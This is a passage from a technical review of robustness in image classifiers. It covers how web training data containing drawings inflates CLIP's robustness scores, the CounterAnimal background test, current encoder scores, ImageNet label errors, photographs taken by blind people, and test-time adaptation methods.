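| Lookalikes of all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

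Retraining CLIP without the images that closely resembled the test sketches lowered its accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% on sketches for a model with this ImageNet accuracy, and the retrained CLIP still scores about 30 points higher than that.

However, the procedure equalises only how close the nearest picture is to each sketch, not how many pictures are fairly close. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million pictures within about 10% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The procedure also measures similarity with a CLIP model. A larger CLIP model gave closely related values, but both models could overlook the same resemblances.

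Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a more serious limit of their experiment. They removed dog sketches that resembled the test sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general and combine that with photographs of dogs. To rule this out, they would have had to remove the whole style, which requires a program that can tell photographs from renditions.

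### How many renditions LAION contains

The team built such a program for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One author sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. Pictures that kept fine texture counted as photographs, even after some editing, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back was ambiguous. Two other authors relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority vote matched the original labels 93% of the time.

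Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained one classifier to pick out photographs and another to pick out renditions. They set both so strictly that 98% of each one's picks from a validation sample were correct. At that setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the sample, so the strict column below gives minimum shares. At the default settings, the classifiers make more mistakes but give a more balanced estimate.

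| Training data | Renditions, strict setting (%) | Renditions, default setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| LAION-200M without lookalikes of the six test sets | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet training set | 0.4 | 1.2 |

At least 16 million pictures in LAION-200M are therefore renditions. About 12 million of them remained after the earlier study removed lookalikes, which probably explains why accuracy on sketches fell so little.

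The test sets are not pure either. At the default setting, the classifiers label 64.4% of ImageNet-R as renditions, 25.8% as ambiguous and 9.8% as photographs. But in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 pictures, only 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous, so the classifiers probably overstate the number of photographs. Even by the hand labels, about one picture in seven is not clearly a rendition. The team made stricter versions of the test sets, which keep 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 pictures and 34,564 of the sketches.

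### CLIP trained on photographs alone

The team also used the strict classifiers to build two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on three other sets of the same size. One was a random sample of LAION-200M, and the other two were LAION-Natural with 13 million or 16 million of its photographs replaced by renditions.

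The table gives average accuracy in percent. The photograph tests are the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 classes in six styles. The rendition tests are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's other five styles.

| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, strict tests | Renditions, strict tests |
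|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Leaving renditions out of the training set roughly halves accuracy on renditions and hardly changes accuracy on photographs. Unlike LAION-Natural, the random sample also includes many ambiguous pictures. But models trained on the two mixed sets, which contain only clear photographs and clear renditions, do as well as those trained on the random sample, so clear renditions are enough to restore the accuracy.

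On most of the strict rendition tests, the model trained on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. This ratio stayed stable for training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures, so it is reasonable to expect the same at 400 million, but nobody has tested that.

The team did not control which objects appear in each training set. If people on the web draw some of the tested objects especially often, part of the gain could come from seeing those objects more rather than from learning the style. Given the size of the effect, this is unlikely to explain most of it.

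Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. Their evidence supports this for renditions but not for shifted photographs, because CLIP keeps its effective robustness on those photographs when trained without renditions.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

With two separate sources, the team could also vary the mix of photographs and renditions. They first kept the total number of pictures fixed and looked for the share of renditions that gave the best combined accuracy on both kinds of test. The paper is inconsistent about the result, recommending one to three photographs per rendition in the text but one to three renditions per photograph in a figure caption. An even split lies within both ranges.

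In a second experiment, they kept the number of photographs fixed and added renditions. A model trained on more photographs needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over. But adding a small number of renditions improves accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improves accuracy on photographs, but this gain soon levels off.

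### Is learning from drawings a flaw?

If CLIP saw drawings in training, that isn't a problem for someone who only needs drawings sorted, and people who recognise sketches have seen plenty of drawings too. But the scores are then weak evidence of how well CLIP would handle styles it has never seen.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP handles these styles in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and added DomainNet pictures in chosen styles, keeping the training sets similar in size. Every model classified the same test sketches.

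| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Also sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Also sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Also sketches of the tested objects | 44.3 |

Adding clip art, paintings and other non-photographic styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though that data contained no sketches. This generalisation to a new style covers about 43% of the gap in accuracy between the first and last rows. Adding sketches of unrelated objects brings this to 70%. The model trained only on photographs reaches 44% of the best accuracy, close to the ratio Mayilvahanan and colleagues found with far more data.

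Sketches of some of the other possible answers, by contrast, lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf's team suspects that the model learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few objects, the model can learn that sketches always show one of those objects, which lowers its accuracy on the test.

The fourth row may also explain the earlier result with lookalikes. Removing sketches of dogs left sketches of thousands of other things, so CLIP could still combine the style with the object. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but say other factors could have contributed.

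This ability barely extended to Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of crude doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles when it had seen doodles of the same object in training, but only 1.7% when it had not. Removing mentions of doodles from the captions did not help. The team found that the neurons the network used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so what it had learned about an object from photographs probably did not help it recognise a doodle of that object.

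Ordinary classifiers trained with labels also gained from varied styles, though CLIP stayed ahead of them. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the training images matter most. Kempf's training sets had about half a million to ten million images, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a model trained on billions.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) looks for data that CLIP is less likely to have seen, testing it on 33 datasets at varying distances from ImageNet. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the more distant datasets, and the paper connects this with domain contamination. Fine-tuning can also damage CLIP's features without contamination, so the result does not distinguish the two explanations.

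### CounterAnimal: a test of CLIP's own habits

Having seen the test styles in its web data could make CLIP look more robust than it is. So could the choice of test sets, because most target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and a model trained on other data may have different ones. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs, to look for CLIP's weaknesses. For each animal, the easy group shows the background on which a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was most accurate, and the hard group shows the one on which it was least accurate.

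The differences are large for some animals. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. It recognised 56.9% of dung beetles on earth but 17.0% of those in a person's hand.

Choosing the best and worst background for one model exaggerates that model's drop, as it did with ObjectNet's controls. The model used to sort the photographs lost 30.2 points between the groups. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the same data lost 20.9, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost 23.5, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 15.4. The other CLIP models also lost a lot, so the test captures something that CLIP models share.

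More data reduced the drop only slightly. For a ViT-L/14, it was 17.6 points with LAION-400M and 16.0 with LAION-2B. With DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, which were filtered more carefully, it was 9.4 and 10.2. The drop also shrank with network size. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it was 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the largest network, although some of this decrease is expected because the larger network is more accurate.

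Wang and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds depends heavily on the prompt. Their main results use a single prompt, "A photo of" plus the class name, which they also used to choose the photographs. With it, the CLIP models scored up to about four points below comparable ImageNet models on the hard group. The table shows the same comparison, in percentages, with OpenAI's own prompts for CLIP.

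| Model | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.6 | 81.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.2 | 74.3 |
| VGG-13, ImageNet | 75.3 | 58.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 76.2 | 58.2 |

With OpenAI's prompts, the CLIP models score within about a point or two of ImageNet models with the same easy-group accuracy. The test still undermines CLIP's reputation for exceptional robustness, because CLIP was far above the ImageNet trend on renditions and is at best level with it here.

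The team also gives a theoretical reason to expect that CLIP's training method offers no special protection against relying on backgrounds. In a simple model with one feature for the object and one for the background, CLIP's loss makes the network align the caption with the background whenever the two nearly always occur together and the background signal is strong enough. The team also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine classes, with a particular background colour in about 80% of each class's pictures, and then tested it with other colours. In line with the theory, fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss made the model no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the colour.

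### Do the backgrounds cause the drop?

The hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested this by removing the backgrounds. A segmentation program outlined the objects in each photograph, and the researchers cropped to the animal and painted everything else grey. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. A version of CLIP that sees the whole picture but also takes the outline as input still had a gap of 15.2 points, compared with 17.0 without the outline.

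Backgrounds therefore account for at most about 43% of the gap in the first experiment. The share may be lower because cropping also enlarges the animal, which could help more with the hard photographs if their animals are smaller.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied which parts of an image CLIP relies on. Their method divides the image into regions with similar features, hides one region at a time and records how much the match with the predicted class name drops. They call a mistake background-driven if the regions that cause the largest drops lie mainly outside the object.

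A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Mistakes caused by the background made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

The method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. Suppose CLIP recognises a polar bear partly by the snow. On grass that cue is missing, so CLIP relies on the animal alone and predicts another kind of bear. The method does not count this mistake as background-driven, because the wrong prediction is based on the animal, even though the missing snow caused it.

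The same paper also measures the effect of backgrounds directly, and there CLIP looks worse. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, from a beach to a kitchen. The resulting 33,000 pictures are the core of a test set called COVAR. Accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs. Some classes lost almost nothing, while three lost more than half. People rated how well the editing had preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5 on average. The drop still includes any effect of the editing itself, and the benchmark gives no comparison with ImageNet models because all 18 models in it are versions of CLIP.

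*From What to How* (2025) does make such a comparison, and it favours CLIP. It found over 220 cases where an internal feature pushes CLIP towards a class for the wrong reason. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from pictures that merely contain a misleading cue, but much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with pictures that contain written words.

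## Current scores and what they say about use outside the benchmarks

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a vector. The encoders that lead these test sets today are much stronger than the CLIP models of 2021. Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2 learned from billions of captioned web pictures, and Meta's DINOv3 learned from pictures without captions.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. "Linear" means researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. None of the recent models is fine-tuned. PE-core G is the largest Perception Encoder.

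| Model | Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 64.3 | 2.7 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| CLIP (2021) | Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 |
| PE-core G (2025) | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 |
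| IronViT (2026) | Zero-shot | 83.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 | – |
| PE-core G (2025) | Linear | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Linear | 89.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | Linear | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |

The first two rows are from OpenAI's 2021 comparison. A ResNet-50 scores 76.1, 63.3, 2.2 and 36.1 on the first four sets, each within two points of the ResNet-101. The zero-shot scores for PE-core and SigLIP 2 come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), whose team re-ran some of Google's tests, and the linear scores come from *DINOv3* (2025). IronViT (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest model in the table and much smaller than the three from 2025. It learned to imitate three existing encoders, two of them from the Perception Encoder and DINOv3 families.

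### A classifier fitted to ImageNet still costs robustness

The table lists PE-core G twice, which allows a repeat of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP experiment on a stronger model. Training a final layer on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points and its ImageNetV2 accuracy by 1.4, but lowers its accuracy by about 4 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and by 8 on ObjectNet. CLIP showed the same pattern.

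On ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues' fitted line predicts 75.8% for the model with its zero-shot classifier and 81.3% with a linear one. The model's effective robustness therefore falls from +4.4 points to +0.3, almost the same final value as CLIP's, although both predictions extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the line. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, is 1.4 points above the line with its linear classifier. On drawings, it also comes close to the models trained with captions, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that robustness does not require captions.

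### Which test sets still separate strong models

ImageNet-R no longer separates models well. Huang and colleagues ran five encoders of similar size under one protocol, and their zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet-R differed by at most 2.3 points. The range was 2.7 points on ImageNet, 2.9 on ImageNetV2, 7.1 on ImageNet-Sketch and 10.4 on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-A still ranks models, but it is no longer hard for the best ones. PE-core G scores higher on it than on ImageNet, partly because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, chosen to be hard to confuse with one another. ObjectNet separates small encoders from large ones (the smallest PE-core scores 71.9% and the largest 88.2%), but the two leading models are 0.2 points apart.

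ImageNet-Sketch has the most room for improvement, with a best score of 77.4%. Models probably can't reach 100%, because the set covers all 1,000 classes, including the lookalike terriers that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of ImageNet-R.

Gains on ImageNet itself have become small. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record 89.3% for a linear classifier, against 89.22% for PE-core G, a difference of roughly 40 of the 50,000 validation images.

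Encoders that tie on these sets can still differ on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* reports corruption scores of 19.6 for DINOv3, 22.7 for PE-core G and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, where lower is better.

### How far label errors limit the top scores

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports new labels for the 31,250 validation images of 625 ImageNet classes. Annotators marked every class shown in each image. They found more than one valid class in 37.9% of the images and none in 4.3%. The original label was valid for 86.2% of the images.

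The last column of the table below gives the share of images on which a model's answer matches an original label that the annotators replaced. It is calculated from the team's published overlaps between the two scoring methods.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels (%) | Accuracy, corrected labels (%) | Matches a rejected label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1 | 90.0 | 5.8 |
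| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 84.1 | 87.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | 2.9 |

A classifier that always named a valid class could match at most about 86% of the original labels, apart from lucky matches on pictures without a valid class. EVA-02 scores higher because it learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes and reproduces them. Above this limit, a better ImageNet score on these classes is therefore weak evidence of better recognition. The exact limit does not apply to all 1,000 classes, because the team left out most of the animal classes that only experts can label.

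The leading encoders score almost the same when the labels are corrected. On ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the validation set that allows several correct labels per image, linear classifiers on PE-core G, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 score 90.4%, 90.5% and 90.4%.

### Chat models and the newest general models

Chat models produce free text, so researchers have to convert their answers into ImageNet classes, and the method affects the score. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of all 1,000 classes and replaced any answer outside the list with the closest name. Qwen3-VL did better when it named the object freely and a program then matched its answer to the nearest class. Many earlier studies offered four choices, which inflates accuracy. Scores were 10 to 15 points lower when the wrong options were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse than when they were random.

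After the labels were corrected, GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 7.7 points instead of 13.7. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current chat models.

*AdaLoop* (2026) reports the newest general models' accuracy under distribution shift on a different kind of test, 24 visual reasoning tasks that include counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) | Drop (points) | Drop on the logit scale |
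|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 80.6 | 12.0 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6 | 73.0 | 14.6 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 22.6 | 0.96 |

Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy drops by almost twice as many percentage points as GPT-6 Astra's. On the logit scale, the three models' drops are about the same, so ordinary accuracy explains most of the difference in percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a line, and the tasks have little in common with naming an object in a photograph.

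### Photographs taken by blind people

Pictures that people took for their own reasons are the best test of whether benchmark gains matter to users. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Bafghi and Gurari, introduces a test set of such pictures called VizWiz-Classification. Blind people took the photos of things around them with their phones and sent them to remote helpers to find out what was in them.

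The team started from 39,189 such pictures, each with five captions. They kept those where at least two captions named one of 218 chosen ImageNet classes. Three crowd workers then marked the classes in each picture, and a class counted if two of them agreed. The final set has 8,900 pictures and 200 classes. More than a third of the pictures have several labels, any of which counts as correct.

Of the 100 models tested, 30 had standard ImageNet training, 60 had a robustness intervention and 10 had extra training data. Their accuracy was 16 to 42 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The best model, VOLO, which has a new architecture, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. The paper's wording suggests that the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes, so part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of classes.

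The robustness interventions did not help. Models that used one had an average effective robustness of 0.1 points, compared with −1.3 for standard models and +3.7 for models trained on extra data. Taori and colleagues had found similar results on other natural distribution shifts.

Poor picture quality accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. Earlier annotators had marked flaws such as blur, bad framing and rotation. The average gap to ImageNet was 41.9 points on flawed pictures but still 31.6 on clean ones. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower on rotated pictures than on clean ones, and 6.0 points lower on blurred ones. The largest drop, 17.5 points, was on pictures with a covered object, but there were only 169 of them.

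These pictures also allow a direct check on ImageNet-C. Across 90 models, a 10-point gain on ImageNet-C's blurred pictures corresponded to a gain of about 4 points on pictures that blind photographers had accidentally blurred. For brightness, the corresponding gain was about 7 points. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers have tuned robustness interventions too closely to the artificial corruptions.

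### Household objects around the world

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes across many countries and income levels. The table compares zero-shot accuracy on 58 Dollar Street classes with accuracy on three of the standard sets, using figures from *Perception Encoder*.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small (B) | 78.2 | 55.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
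| SigLIP 2, medium (L) | 83.1 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 57.6 |
| SigLIP 2, large (g) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| PE-core, small (B) | 78.4 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 52.1 |
| PE-core, medium (L) | 83.5 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| PE-core, large (G) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.3 |

From the smallest to the largest SigLIP 2 model, accuracy rises by 35.5 points on ImageNet-A and 14.4 on ObjectNet, but by only 3.4 on Dollar Street. On the logit scale, the Dollar Street gain is less than a third of the ImageNet gain. PE-core gains 10.2 points on Dollar Street, which on the logit scale is nearly as much as it gains on ImageNet. Model families that improve similarly on the standard sets can therefore improve very differently on photographs from homes around the world.

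Each Dollar Street score is an average over all homes, so it doesn't show whether the models do worse in poorer homes than in richer ones, or whether that difference is growing or shrinking.

Models that score nearly the same on the ImageNet sets can also differ widely on other tasks. The largest PE-core and SigLIP 2 models differ by at most about two points on each of the six sets. On iNaturalist 2017, where models must identify the exact species in wildlife photographs, PE-core scores 41.1% and SigLIP 2 31.5%. ObjectNet scores depend on which classes are included. PE-core G scores 88.2% on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet but 79.0% on all 313.

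### The sets as a testing ground for adaptation

Researchers now often use these sets to test methods that adapt CLIP without labels while it is in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 such methods on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C, mostly with CLIP ViT-B/16.

TPT, a well-known method, makes many altered copies of a test picture, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to make CLIP's average prediction for them more certain. This raised average accuracy on the four natural sets from 57.2% to 59.9%. ZERO reached 60.9% by taking a vote among CLIP's predictions for the confident copies, without updating anything, so most of TPT's gain seems to come from using several copies of the picture. The best method, TPS, reached 63.0%.

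No method scored best on every kind of shift. BCA, which keeps running statistics for each class, beat plain CLIP on ImageNet-A (56.1% against 47.9%) but did worse on sketches (35.8% against 46.1%) and ImageNet-C (3.9% against 25.5%).

This use of the test sets rests on several assumptions:

- **ImageNet is the starting point.** The comparison reports each method's "drop" from ImageNet to the average of the four natural sets. Two of the four have only 200 classes, and plain CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. The average drop therefore mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of an easier task.
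- **The settings are right in advance.** Changing the learning rate moved TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1. A user without labels cannot find the best value.
- **The classes are about equally common.** Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, push CLIP's predictions in each batch towards an even spread over all classes, to stop it from answering with the same few classes every time. They beat the strongest competing method by 4.8 points on ImageNet-C, which has exactly 50 pictures per class. In VizWiz-Classification, one class has 4 pictures and another has 1,311. On such a stream, an even spread is the wrong target.
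- **The old encoder is worth adapting.** The smallest PE-core has an image network of about the same size as CLIP ViT-B/16. Without any adaptation, it averages 72.2% on the same four natural sets, nine points more than the best adapted CLIP.

The last point also holds when a few labelled examples are available. On a standard set of 11 classification tasks, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that PE-core L, used zero-shot, matches the best published results of methods that adapt CLIP with a few labelled pictures per class. Those methods add little to a simple classifier once the features are good.

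### How robustness relates to other qualities

Robustness is one of several things a user may want from a classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness, size, and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right).

More accurate models tended to do better on most of the other measures. They kept more of their accuracy on shifted images, relied less on backgrounds and performed more evenly across classes. Calibration was largely unrelated to the rest. Robustness to adversarial attacks had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to changes of style, so a good adversarial score is no evidence of a good score on the other two.

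Models trained with captions stood out. The team compared 24 of them with the same image networks trained on labels:

| Measure | Trained on labels | Trained with captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy kept under corruption | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy kept under a change of style | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.004 | 0.034 |

These models can score 1.00 even if style affects them. The measure divides accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of altered or simplified pictures by ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-R's smaller number of classes raises this ratio, as does the captioned models' lower ImageNet accuracy. The measure includes no shifted photographs, so it covers only the kind of shift on which contamination of the training data matters most. Hesse and colleagues found that the captioned models still beat others with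 similarly large training sets, which they take as a sign of an advantage beyond dataset size. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they did not hold the training images fixed.

To rank models overall, the team combines the nine measures into a QUBA score. With $s_i$ for a model's result on measure $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation across models, and $w_i$ for a weight,

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

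Higher calibration error and larger size lower a model's score. The best model, a medium-sized EVA-02 network, is on average 1.08 standard deviations better than a typical model. ResNet-50 ranks 214th and CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks 243rd.

CLIP's low rank depends heavily on the weights used in the score. By default, each kind of robustness has a weight of one third out of a total of six, so robustness to changes of style, CLIP's main strength, makes up one eighteenth of the score. Size counts three times as much, at one sixth, and CLIP has 427 million parameters, including its text network. Users can set their own weights, and someone who sorts drawings would rank CLIP far above ResNet-50.
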